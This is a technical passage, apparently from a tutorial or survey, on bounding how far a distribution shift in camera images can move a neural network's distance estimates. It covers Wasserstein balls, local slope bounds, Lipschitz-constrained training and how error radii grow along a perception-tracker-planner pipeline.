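| Input radius | Output radius with slope bound 20 for all images | Output radius with β = 100 m for the steep 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 m | 0.102 m |
| 0.01 | 0.2 m | 0.12 m |
| 0.1 | 2 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 | 20 m | 2.1 m |

At a radius of 0.1, the trade helps as long as the steep images make up less than 1.8% of the total, because it reduces the bound by (20 − 2) × 0.1 = 1.8 m and adds 100 m times their share.

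The order p matters even more. For p = 2, the inequality in step 2 contains squares, so β becomes 100² = 10,000. The radius is then √(2² × 0.1² + 0.001 × 10,000) ≈ 3.2 m, which is larger than the 2 m from a slope bound of 20. No other choice of α and β gives a radius below 2 m, because moving the steep 0.1% of the images by 3.16 units each uses up a W_2 radius of 0.1 and can change their estimates by 63 m. The resulting W_2 distance at the output is 63 × √0.001 ≈ 2 m. If the planner needs only a W_1 radius at the output, the engineer can still get 0.3 m, because the W_2 ball lies inside the W_1 ball of the same radius and the formula for p = 1 applies.

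### Choosing between α and β

Figueiredo and colleagues illustrate the choice with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25, its slope at x = 0. They take p = 2 and the point c = 5, where the curve is nearly flat. Three of the valid pairs (α, β) are:

- (0.25², 0), from the global constant;
- (0.13², 0), because any move from 5 that crosses the steep part also crosses flat parts, so the output never changes by more than 0.13 times the distance moved;
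- (0.09², 0.4), because the output can change by less than 1 in total, however far the input moves.

If all of the centre's mass were at 5, the last pair would give a better bound than the middle one only for a radius above about 6.7, because the full β of 0.4 would be added to the sum under the root. If 1% of the mass were there, β would add only 0.004.

Minimising the radius over all valid pairs is hard for a general network, so their algorithm considers only pairs with α = 0 or β = 0:

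1. For each point, compute the smallest α that works with β = 0, and the smallest β that works with α = 0.
2. Compute the radius with β = 0 everywhere.
3. Sort the points from the largest α to the smallest.
4. Replace the first point's α with its β, so that the next α on the list becomes α_max, and compute the radius again.
5. Continue down the list, and stop as soon as the radius goes up.

The stopping rule can miss most of the possible reduction in the radius. Suppose the steep 0.1% of the images are ten out of 10,000, each with a slope bound of 20. Replacing the first one leaves α_max at 20 and adds 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 m, so the radius rises from 2 m to 2.01 m, and the algorithm stops and returns 2 m. Replacing all ten would reduce the radius to 0.3 m. An engineer should go through the whole list and keep the smallest radius, which takes hardly any extra computation once the α's and β's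 are known.

The duality proof suggests a better choice, which is to use one α for every point, with the smallest β each point then needs, and search over α. Using different α's can't improve the bound, because raising them all to α_max leaves the first term of the formula unchanged and can only lower the β's. In the running example with α = 2, the steep images need a β of only 90 m. Their estimates can change by 20 m per unit for at most 5 units before they reach the limit of 100 m, and the α term covers 10 m of that. The radius is then 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29 m, and a network that fits these slope bounds could reach it.

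To find α and β for a network, Figueiredo and colleagues use bound propagation, which splits the input space into regions and computes linear functions that lie above and below f(x) − f(c) in each. They then compute the norm of the upper limits and the norm of the lower limits, and take the larger. This is correct for a single output, such as a distance, but the result can be too small for several outputs. For example, if one output can change by 0 to 1 and another by −1 to 0, the upper limits (1, 0) and the lower limits (0, −1) both have norm 1, but the change (1, −1) has norm √2. Taking the limit that is larger in absolute value for each output, and then computing the norm, fixes this.

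### Why the bound must cover every input

The inequality in step 2 must hold for every input x, including inputs far outside c_k's region, because a W_1 ball of positive radius contains distributions that place a little mass that far away.

If the radius ε is 0, the engineer knows the input distribution exactly and only has to account for moving its mass to the points c_k. Each input moves to the point of its own region, so α_k and β_k only have to hold within region k. Theorem 5.2 covers this case and multiplies each α_k by the distance that mass moves within region k, so a steep region no longer sets the α for all the others.

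The bound of Theorem 5.1 does not generally approach that of Theorem 5.2 as ε falls to 0. In the example from Figueiredo and colleagues, f doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. Moving all the mass from (0, 0) to (0, δ) shifts the output by 0.1δ, which is the bound Theorem 5.2 gives. Theorem 5.1 gives 2δ because it uses only the length of the move, not its direction, and a move of length δ along the first coordinate would shift the output by 2δ.

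The recorded images in the running example don't need this replacement. Merging similar images would reduce the number of slope bounds to compute, but it would make δ too large. Two frames that differ by 0.01 in every pixel are 10 units apart, so replacing every image with a neighbour that far away would give δ = 10, a hundred times the radius of the ball.

If the centre is a continuous distribution, the engineer has to choose the points. The proof that the error can be made as small as desired uses a uniform grid, and the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Placing more points where the probability is high lowers the error bound. For a four-dimensional function and 1,000 points, the bound was 0.21 with optimised points and 0.62 with evenly spaced ones. But even with optimised points, the error was larger in four dimensions than in one, where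 1,000 points gave 0.009, and the method is impractical for an input of a million pixels.

### Comparison with the Lipschitz rule

Figueiredo and colleagues tested their bounds on three small discrete-time systems with random noise at each step: a neural-network layer with three neurons, the mountain car (a standard control benchmark with nonlinear but bounded motion), and a linear model of four connected water tanks. They approximated the distribution of each system's state with about 100 points and bounded the W_2 distance between the true distribution and the approximation. They also estimated the actual distance from 500,000 samples.

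| System | Step | Estimated distance | Lipschitz rule | α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer | 1 | 0.012 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| Network layer | 2 | 0.009 | 0.244 | 0.136 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 0.030 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Four tanks | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Four tanks | 2 | 0.079 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The first step starts from a known distribution and uses Theorem 5.2, while the second starts from a ball and uses Theorem 5.1. For the two nonlinear systems, the new bounds are up to 1.8 times smaller than the Lipschitz rule's. The bounds for the linear tanks are no smaller, because a linear map has the same steepest slope from every point. Figueiredo and colleagues write that their bounds can be orders of magnitude smaller, which happens in these tests only on the mountain car after many steps.

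All the experiments used p = 2, where a large β on a rare point increases the bound much more than it does for p = 1, so the results may understate how well the method could work for a W_1 ball. The systems had at most ten dimensions, and the bounds at the second step were still 3 to 15 times the estimated distance.

In another test, they increased the radius of the input ball. For the functions with bounded outputs, the new bound stopped growing beyond a certain radius, because the algorithm had switched almost every point to α = 0. The Lipschitz bound kept growing in proportion to the radius.

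### Passing the ball through one layer at a time

An engineer could also apply Theorem 5.1 to each layer in turn, pushing the centre's points through the layer, computing the new radius, and using the resulting ball as the input to the next layer.

Recentring doesn't improve the bound if every layer uses its global Lipschitz constant, because the radius after K layers is still the product bound ε · L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K. It helps only if the layers are less steep, measured from the points where the centre distribution has mass, than their global constants allow.

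The function g(x) = σ(8σ(x) − 4) applies the sigmoid σ twice. The first sigmoid has a global Lipschitz constant of 0.25 and the second, with its factor of 8, has one of 2, so their product is 0.5.

- If the centre's mass is at x = 0, both sigmoids are at their steepest point. The slope bounds are 0.25 and 2, and the output radius is 0.5ε, as before.
- If the mass is at x = 5, the first slope bound is 0.125. The first sigmoid returns 0.993, so the input of the second is about 3.95, where the curve is nearly flat again. Its slope bound, including the factor of 8, is 1.17. The output radius is 0.147ε, about a third of the first answer.

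The slope bound for the whole function g from x = 5 is 0.141, so the layer-by-layer bound is only slightly looser here. The gap can be larger in a deep network, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest studying the composition as a whole instead of applying their theorem repeatedly.

ReLU layers make this harder. If any neuron is active at a centre point, increasing its input changes its output by the same amount, so the slope bound of the ReLU step alone is 1, which equals its global constant. To get a smaller bound, the engineer has to treat a weight matrix and the ReLU after it as one layer. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(10x − 30) for inputs between 0 and 4, and the centre's mass is at x = 0. The neuron stays off until x = 3 and reaches 10 at x = 4, so its slope bound from 0 is 10/4 = 2.5, compared with a weight of 10.

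The bound also depends on where the engineer uses β. Suppose the steepness comes from the first half of the network, whose outputs are never more than 50 units apart, and the second half has a slope bound of 10. Using β at the halfway point adds 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 to the radius there, which the second half's slope bound multiplies to 0.5 m. Using β once for the whole network adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 m, since no estimate can change by more than 100 m.

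Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, had already worked out a layer-by-layer method for networks with random weights, including Bayesian networks and networks with dropout. Their aim was to approximate the distribution of the network's output for a given input by a mixture of Gaussians, with a proven limit on the W_2 error. For each layer, the method does the following:

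1. Start with a mixture of Gaussians for the layer's input.
2. Compress it into a mixture with fewer components, so that the calculation stays manageable.
3. Move the mass to a finite set of points, each of which takes the mass nearest to it.
4. Apply the activation function to each point, which is now exact.
5. Multiply by the next layer's random weights. If the weights are Gaussian, each point becomes a Gaussian, so the result is a new mixture.

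Steps 2 and 3 introduce errors that the method can compute. If E_k is the error bound before layer k, the next one is

E_{k+1} = L_k · (E_k + compression error + error from moving mass to points).

L_k is the activation's Lipschitz constant times the root-mean-square Lipschitz constant of the random weight layer. If the weights are fixed and the centre has finitely many points, the compression and discretisation errors are zero, and starting from E₁ = ε gives the product of layer norms.

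Like Theorems 5.1 and 5.2, the method can use local slopes for only part of the error. In step 3, each unit of mass moves to a known point inside a known region, so the method can use the activation's steepest slope within that region. The inherited error E_k has no known direction or starting point, so the method multiplies it by the global constant. Adams, Patanè and colleagues note that the local version of step 3 is generally tighter but takes more computation, because it requires a slope and an average distance for every region.

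They prove that the total error can be made as small as desired, but early layers need much more precision than late ones. In their proof, the error allowed at layer k is the total divided by K · L_k · … · L_K, where K is the number of hidden layers. With five hidden layers and L_k = 3 for each, the error allowed is 1/1,215 of the total at the first layer, before later layers multiply it, and 1/15 at the last. The error from a grid of points is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points per dimension, so the first layer needs about 81 times as many points per dimension as the last if the distributions are otherwise alike. They report that the computation grows with depth, though fairly small mixtures were usually accurate.

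Theorem 5.1 came a year later from a group that includes two of the same researchers. It replaces the global constant for the inherited error with the slopes measured from the centre's points.

### First-order sensitivity

For very small balls, an engineer can estimate the effect of a shift from the gradients at the recorded images alone. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, apply such an estimate to image classifiers. Let V(ε) be the worst average loss over a W_p ball of radius ε, with p above 1. Then

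V(ε) = V(0) + ε · (average of ‖gradient‖^q)^(1/q) + a remainder that shrinks faster than ε,

where q = p/(p − 1) and the gradient is that of the loss with respect to the image. (The norm is the dual of the one that measures image changes, which for L2 is L2 itself.) For the W_∞ ball, q is 1 and the factor is the average gradient norm. For W_2 it is the root mean square.

Suppose the error in the running example has a gradient norm of 2 at 99.9% of the images and 20 at the rest. The factor is 2.02 for W_∞ and 2.10 for W_2, so at a radius of 0.1 the worst-case average error would rise by about 0.2 m in either case. The rare steep images count for more as p falls. The factor is 10.7 at p = 1.1 and approaches the largest gradient norm, 20, as p approaches 1.

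The estimate can miss a change completely. For the two-neuron network with all the mass at −0.5, the gradient is 0, so the formula gives no change. In a W_2 ball of radius ε up to 1, the average output can rise by ε²/2 if a share ε² of the mass moves by 1. That is consistent with the formula, because ε² shrinks faster than ε. In a W_1 ball, the average can rise by almost ε, as in the earlier example of this network. This first-order change cannot be detected from the gradients at the centre, which is why the formula needs p above 1 and does not apply to the W_1 ball in the running example.

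Bai and colleagues use the estimate to calculate a lower bound on the share of a classifier's accuracy that survives an attack. The calculation took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds for 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. They list "certified bounds" among their contributions, but the unknown remainder means the bound is not guaranteed at any particular radius. At a radius of 8/255 under the W_∞ ball, the bound was false for some networks because it was higher than the accuracy left after an actual attack. They acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and hold only for small attacks.

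*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends this kind of formula to second and higher orders, which should make it accurate over a wider range of radii. But every derivative of the two-neuron network is 0 at −0.5, so an expansion that uses only derivatives at the centre's points would still predict no change there. An engineer can use the first-order formula to find which images matter most, but not to set the radius of the planner's ball.

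### Probabilistic Lipschitz constants

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a different way to give rare steep places less weight, requiring only that most pairs of nearby inputs have similar outputs. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, adopt this idea and call it probabilistic Lipschitzness. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the same distribution D. A network has the property if

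‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖

holds with probability at least 1 − η, given that x and x′ are within r of each other. Here k is the slope that the engineer wants to prove, and η is the share of nearby pairs that may break it.

Proving the property requires a formula for D, so the paper uses a generative model, a second network that turns random Gaussian numbers into images. Its algorithm, PROLIP, works on boxes in the space of those Gaussian numbers. For each box, it computes a larger box that contains every image the generator can produce from it, and bounds the local Lipschitz constant of f on that larger box. It also computes a lower bound on the original box's probability, which is easy under a Gaussian distribution. If the bound on the Lipschitz constant is below k, the proof search adds the original box's probability to a running total.

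As the paper's introduction describes it, that total is the probability that one input falls in a box that passed. But the definition is about pairs of inputs, so both have to fall in the same box. If two boxes each hold almost half the probability and both pass, two independent inputs still land in different boxes about half the time, and f could be very steep between them.

Even a correct proof would not give the planner a radius. Both inputs come from D, so the property does not limit f on images that D never produces, and a shifted distribution can put mass on those images. For example, if D covers only the flat stretch of the two-neuron network, the property holds with k = 0 and η = 0 for any r, yet a shift can change the output distribution. For the same reason, Mangal and colleagues' claim that η = 0 and r = ∞ give back the ordinary global Lipschitz constant holds only if D covers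 the whole input space.

Theorem 5.1 also allows the slope limit to fail with small probability, but only one of the two inputs is drawn from the known distribution. The other can be any image, which makes the slope bounds harder to prove but lets the engineer use them after the distribution shifts.

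## Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

An engineer who trains the network can fix its Lipschitz bound in advance, instead of looking for the best bound on a given network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying its output by 4 gives a network with a constant of at most 4. In 2018, Cranko and colleagues recommended limiting each layer this way.

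The network should also be able to reach its Lipschitz bound. If its true constant is far below the bound, the output radius is larger than necessary, and the network is flatter than the bound requires, which can make it less accurate.

The function |x| shows how the training methods differ. Its constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training. In the network for |x|, both layers have norm √2, so normalising them turns |x| into |x|/2. The product of the layer norms, which bounds the Lipschitz constant, is now 1, but the true constant is ½. Composing ten copies of the normalised network gives |x|/1,024, and the bound is still 1. Multiplying the output by 1,024 restores |x| but raises the bound to 1,024.

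*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, cites a proof by Anil and colleagues that no stack of ReLU layers, each with norm at most 1, can represent |x| at its full slope. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes more generally that limiting the norm product restricts a network more than limiting L itself.

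Normalisation also controls only how much a layer stretches its input in the direction it stretches most. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, both layers have norm 1, but together they multiply each coordinate by 0.1.

Because the power method can underestimate the spectral norm, dividing by its estimate can leave a layer with a norm slightly above 1. Brau and colleagues describe the consequences of errors in this kind of software. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a program that certifies classifiers and found flaws in the original implementation. In one demonstration, the original implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits against changes of up to 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance. Gram iteration works on the whole matrix instead of one vector and bounds the norm from above,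 so it avoids the power method's underestimation.

### Orthogonal layers and activations that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Gradient descent would normally break this property, so many methods train a free matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one. The Cayley transform does this with

Q = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A),

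where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. For example, if A = [ 0 , −a ; a , 0 ], then Q is a rotation by 2·arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn. Training can change a freely, and Q always remains a rotation. A half turn would need an infinite a. Luo and colleagues note the general version of this gap, which is that the Cayley transform misses every orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

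ReLU would still lose length by setting negative values to zero. GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, loses nothing because it only changes their order. With it, a network can compute |x| exactly:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2.
2. Sort the pair, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Subtract the second from the first and divide by √2, which gives |x|.

Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product of the norms equals the true constant.

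The same holds for deep networks with a single output. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix. If the rows of every matrix are orthonormal and the activations preserve the gradient's length, that length is 1 almost everywhere, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact. A layer with more outputs than inputs can't have orthonormal rows, so the gradient may shrink there.

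This exactness limits the methods of the last two sections. When the gradient has length 1 at every image, the local constant and the slope bound from every image are also at least 1. The methods then gain nothing from flat regions, because there are none, and only the limited output range can still help.

A ReLU layer can also avoid losing slope if it adds its input to its output. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, although the general bound for a residual block gives 1 + 2 = 3. Brau and colleagues report a proof that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 on a bounded region. The proof covers networks with one output, such as the distance network.

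Convolutions are harder to make length-preserving. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution within a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels between orthogonal matrices. Training updates those matrices directly, using an approximation that lets them drift slightly from orthogonality, and makes them orthogonal again after every epoch. An engineer should check the finished weights, since 100 matrices that each stretch vectors by up to 1% could give a Lipschitz constant of 2.7.

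For transformers, Brau and colleagues know of none that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Semidefinite constraints during training

LipSDP, the semidefinite program that bounds a whole network at once, gives the original ReLU network for |x| a bound of exactly 1. Its condition requires an expression to be nonpositive, and with both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, that expression is −(u − q₁ + q₂)². A training method that enforces this condition therefore allows the network without changes. The layers each have norm √2, so multiplying their norms gives a bound of 2, and the semidefinite bound is the better choice here.

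The condition is hard to impose during training because it is convex in the weights or in the multipliers, but not in both together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* rewrites the network so that the condition becomes convex in the new variables, although the training problem as a whole remains nonconvex. On MNIST, this method, Lip-Loop, produced a network with a Lipschitz constant of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% without the constraint. On a synthetic task with two inputs, it reduced the constant from 339 to 35, but accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.2%.

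The same paper's faster method, RS-LMI, is not safe to rely on. The paper justifies it by claiming that the semidefinite bound always equals the product of the layer norms, but the network for |x| is a counterexample. RS-LMI also tests each weight matrix W only on a fixed random set of directions, the columns of a matrix G. If WG = 0, the penalty is zero however large W is, so training can increase W in directions that G doesn't cover. The paper's claim that the bound holds with high probability doesn't follow when training adapts W to a fixed G.

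Sandwich layers build the condition into the layer, so it holds for any parameters without a separate constraint. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks six kinds of constrained network by accuracy on 121 tasks. Sandwich layers had an average rank of 2.0 and orthogonal layers 3.4, where 1 is best.

### What the constraint costs

Most published results are for classifiers, and their constants can mislead. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 divides its constant by 100 and changes no prediction. The useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin large enough to prove that no change up to a given size could alter the answer. Hu and colleagues report these results for networks whose constant is 1 by design:

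| Images | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy for L2 changes up to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The ImageNet accuracy is about 22 points below that of the robustly trained Swin-L in the earlier table of attacks. For changes of up to 1, a separately trained network had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training the largest network took 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier constrained network with 86 million parameters.

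Training for a small Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy more on harder images. When *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) made a penalty on steep slopes 100 times stronger, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A penalty like this doesn't prove any bound on L.

Results are more encouraging on perception tasks closer to driving. *LipSSD* (2026) constrains the Lipschitz constant of an object detector, which remained competitive with the ordinary version on KITTI (driving scenes) and LARD (runway images) but did worse on the more varied photographs of Pascal VOC. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at the usual speed. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that label every pixel, and does so fast enough for real-time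 use, but these networks are less accurate than slower methods that average over many noisy copies of the image.

Regression results are scarcer. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) estimates a camera's position and angle relative to a known object, using a network with a fixed Lipschitz bound. For a slow-vehicle sign and runway markings, every measured error was within the certified limit. The method requires the object's exact shape, which a driver cannot assume they know for the car ahead. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) fixes which neurons are active on each training example, which makes the semidefinite training problem convex in the remaining weights. On some small public datasets, the resulting networks had the lowest median error across clean and attacked inputs,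 but they had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and did not process images.

### The lower limit that accuracy sets

A distance network can't divide its output by 100, because its output is in metres. Suppose two scenes have true distances s and s′ that differ by Δs, and their images differ by Δx. If the network is accurate to within η on both, the triangle inequality gives

|Δs| ≤ |s − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − s′| ≤ 2η + L‖Δx‖,

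and therefore

L ≥ (|Δs| − 2η) / ‖Δx‖.

Suppose a distant car is 10 m further away in one scene than in another, the images differ by 2, and the network must be accurate to within 1 m. Its two estimates must then differ by at least 8 m, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least 8/2 = 4, whatever the architecture or training method. A network with L = 2 could change its estimate by at most 4 m between the two scenes, so it would be wrong by at least 3 m on one of them.

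The same argument is well known in image reconstruction. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) gives two signals that are 0.4 apart but whose measurements differ by only 0.005566. A network that reconstructs both exactly needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 72.

The limit depends on how much of the image changes. In a rough example, a camera shows a 1.8 m wide car at a distance of s metres as a square 1,800/s pixels wide. The car differs from its background by 0.23 in every pixel, and nothing else changes.

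| True distances | Width of the car in pixels | Pixels that differ | Distance between the images | Lower limit on L for η = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m and 20 m | 180 and 90 | 24,300 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| 30 m and 50 m | 60 and 36 | 2,304 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 90 m and 100 m | 20 and 18 | 76 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 m and 100 m | 30 and 18 | 576 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

Distant cars set the limit because they cover so few pixels. The last row gives the highest value for any pair of distances up to 100 m. In that row, the true distances differ by four times as much as in the pair at 90 m and 100 m, but the images are less than three times as far apart, because the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels that differ.

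Fog raises the limit because it lowers the contrast, which moves the images closer together. If the contrast falls from 0.23 to 0.05, the highest limit rises from 6.9 to 32. If a small car nearby and a large car further away produce the same image, no network can be accurate on both. Real scenes also change in ways the sketch leaves out, such as where the car meets the road, and these changes lower the limit.

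An engineer can compute the limit from pairs of real images. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) similarly suggests setting L to the constant measured on the training data. But recorded images usually also differ in their backgrounds, which makes ‖Δx‖ large and the limit too low. Pairs from a simulator that moves only the car would give a better estimate.

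In the running example, the network had a global constant of 50 and an error radius of 5 m. By the sketch, no training method could reduce the constant below 6.9 or the radius below 0.69 m while keeping the network accurate to within 1 m at every distance up to 100 m. A radius of 0.69 m would still allow about one estimate in nine to have an unsafe error of 6 m.

The limit also applies to the slope bounds from individual images, because each pair compares one image directly with another. In the sketch, every image of a car 10 m away or more needs a slope bound above 2. The radius of 0.3 m in the previous section assumed a slope bound of 2 for 99.9% of the images, so an accurate network could not achieve that radius here.

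Giving the network an easier task can lower the limit. If the engineer trains it to return the true distance up to 50 m and to return 50 m for anything further away, it no longer has to distinguish 60 m from 100 m, and the highest limit in the sketch falls to 1.6. This leaves room for a slope bound of 2, and a network that reached L = 1.6 everywhere would have an error radius of 0.16 m. The cap adds only underestimates, which are safe in this example. It may matter little for a car in town, but on a motorway the planner may need to start braking for a stopped car more than 50 m away.

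## How the radius grows along a pipeline and around a feedback loop

The planner's 2 m error ball describes only one network. In the car, a tracker and a planner act on that network's estimate, and the car's movements then change the next camera image. Each module multiplies the radius of its input ball by its Lipschitz bound and adds its own error.

### The recursion

Let P_k be the true distribution of the inputs to module k, and let C_k be the centre of a ball that contains it, at a distance of at most ε_k. The engineer models the module by a map f_k with Lipschitz constant L_k. The real module may differ a little from this map, for example because the car's chip rounds the network's weights. Let δ_k be a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the real output distribution P_{k+1} and f_k#P_k. By the triangle inequality,

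W_p(P_{k+1}, f_k#C_k) ≤ W_p(P_{k+1}, f_k#P_k) + W_p(f_k#P_k, f_k#C_k) ≤ δ_k + L_k·ε_k.

With f_k#C_k as the next centre, the next radius is therefore

ε_{k+1} = L_k · ε_k + δ_k.

If the engineer also replaces the new centre with a simpler one, the distance between the two centres goes into δ_k.

The bound δ_k has to hold for the shifted inputs as well as the recorded ones. Comparing the rounded network with the original on recorded images measures the error only at the centre of the ambiguity set. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (Rudolf and Schweizer, 2015) instead uses the largest distance between the two modules' outputs over all single inputs. This maximum bounds the distance between the output distributions for every input distribution, because a distribution is an average over single inputs.

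A random system can produce many outputs from one input. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of W_1(outputs from x, outputs from x′) divided by the distance between x and x′. Randomness can give a finite constant to a module that otherwise has none, such as the rule that brakes when the estimated distance is below 15 m. If the rule instead draws a new threshold uniformly between 10 m and 20 m each time, the probability of braking changes by 0.1 per metre of estimated distance within that range, so its constant for W_1 is 0.1.

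### A chain of three modules

In the running example, the images start with a radius of 0.1 and the network's slope bound is 20. A tracker with a constant of 1.2 then smooths the estimate, and a planner with a constant of 0.5 turns it into a target position for the car. (The tracker also uses earlier frames, which this calculation leaves out.) Suppose the network and the tracker each add an error of δ = 0.05 m. The radii are:

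- after perception, 20 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 2.05 m;
- after the tracker, 1.2 × 2.05 + 0.05 = 2.51 m;
- after the planner, 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.255 m.

Each error passes only through the modules that come after it, so the final radius splits into three parts:

| Source | Size where it arises | Multiplied by | Share of the final radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the images | 0.1 | 20 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 12 | 1.2 m |
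| Error of the perception network | 0.05 m | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.03 m |
| Error of the tracker | 0.05 m | 0.5 | 0.025 m |

Removing both module errors would reduce the radius by 0.055 m, and cutting the network's slope bound from 20 to 18 would reduce it by 0.12 m. If image compression moved each image by 0.05 before it reached the network, that error alone would add 0.6 m.

### What a centre and a radius leave out

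As with the layers of a network, the product of the modules' Lipschitz constants, 12, can be much larger than the constant of the whole chain. Suppose the network's estimate changes by up to 20 m per unit of pixel distance when the estimate is above 50 m, and by up to 4 m otherwise. Suppose also that the planner acts on the estimate directly and treats every distance above 50 m as 50 m. Changes in the estimate above 50 m then have no effect on the planner's target. The target moves by at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 m per unit, while the product of the two constants is 20 × 0.5 = 10.

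If a modular contract passes on only a centre and a radius, the planner's engineer can't use this fact. The engineer knows how far the estimates may move on average, but not that the large moves all happen above 50 m.

A ball also loses the relations between a module's outputs. Suppose one module returns the pair (10x, 10x) and the next subtracts the second number from the first. The result is always 0, but the modules' Lipschitz constants are 10√2 and √2, so the recursion gives a radius of 20ε. The radius is too large because the ball between the modules contains distributions in which the two numbers differ, although the first module cannot produce them.

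For linear modules, an engineer could propagate the transport cost as well, by applying the reshaped-cost theorem of Aolaritei and colleagues to each module in turn. The resulting ball can be too small, because the cost after the first module may not satisfy the theorem's condition on perpendicular moves.

For example, let the first module multiply two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and let the second add them. The output is x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the correct radius is about 1.005ε. Applying the theorem twice gives about 0.2ε, because the second application splits every output move equally between the two coordinates, and moving the second coordinate requires an input move ten times as large. Multiplying the matrices first and applying the theorem once gives the correct radius, and Aolaritei and colleagues do this for their control system.

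### Modules with several inputs

Many modules take two inputs that come from the same source. For example, a planner might use both the image and the distance estimate computed from it. Separate balls around the distributions of images and estimates do not give a ball around the distribution of pairs, because they don't constrain which estimate goes with which image.

Suppose the tracker returns the median of the last three estimates, and glare spoils one frame in a thousand. The median removes every bad estimate if the spoiled frames are always far apart, but it is wrong nearly as often as the network if they come in long runs. Each frame has the same distribution in both cases, so a ball of single-frame distributions cannot separate them. The engineer has to use a ball of distributions over short clips instead.

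If two inputs come from one source, the engineer can go back to that source. The map x → (f(x), x) satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖² ≤ (L² + 1) · ‖x − x′‖²,

so its constant is at most √(L² + 1). With L = 20 and ε = 0.1, the pairs lie in a ball of radius 2.0025 around the recorded pairs. For two networks that read the same image, the constant is at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

This joint ball is valid but may be too large for the next module, because it no longer limits the images to an average move of 0.1. Suppose the planner's target moves by up to 0.5 m per metre of estimate and 3 m per unit of pixel distance. The planner's Lipschitz constant on pairs of estimate and image is then √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04, which gives a radius of 6.1 m. Adding the constants along the two paths from image to target instead gives 0.5 × 20 + 3 = 13, and a radius of 13 × 0.1 = 1.3 m.

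The true distance is another input from the same source. To bound an error at the end of the chain, the engineer has to carry the true distance through every module, paired with that module's output. The running example's cost adds the changes in the two quantities, so the planner's Lipschitz constant on these pairs is max(0.5, 1) = 1 and the radius stays at 2.51 m. An engineer can avoid this by also halving the weight on true distance in the cost for the planner's output.

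Independent inputs are easier to handle. If a state and its noise are independent, Figueiredo and colleagues note that their joint distribution is no farther from the product of the two centre distributions than the sum of the two radii. For W_2 with the L2 norm, this bound tightens to the square root of the sum of the squared radii, so radii of 0.1 and 0.05 combine to 0.112 rather than 0.15. Aolaritei and colleagues prove the same for repeated draws, so if the noise at one step has a W_2 radius of 0.1, a sequence of ten independent draws has a radius of √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32. Consecutive camera frames are not independent, so neither result covers the tracker.

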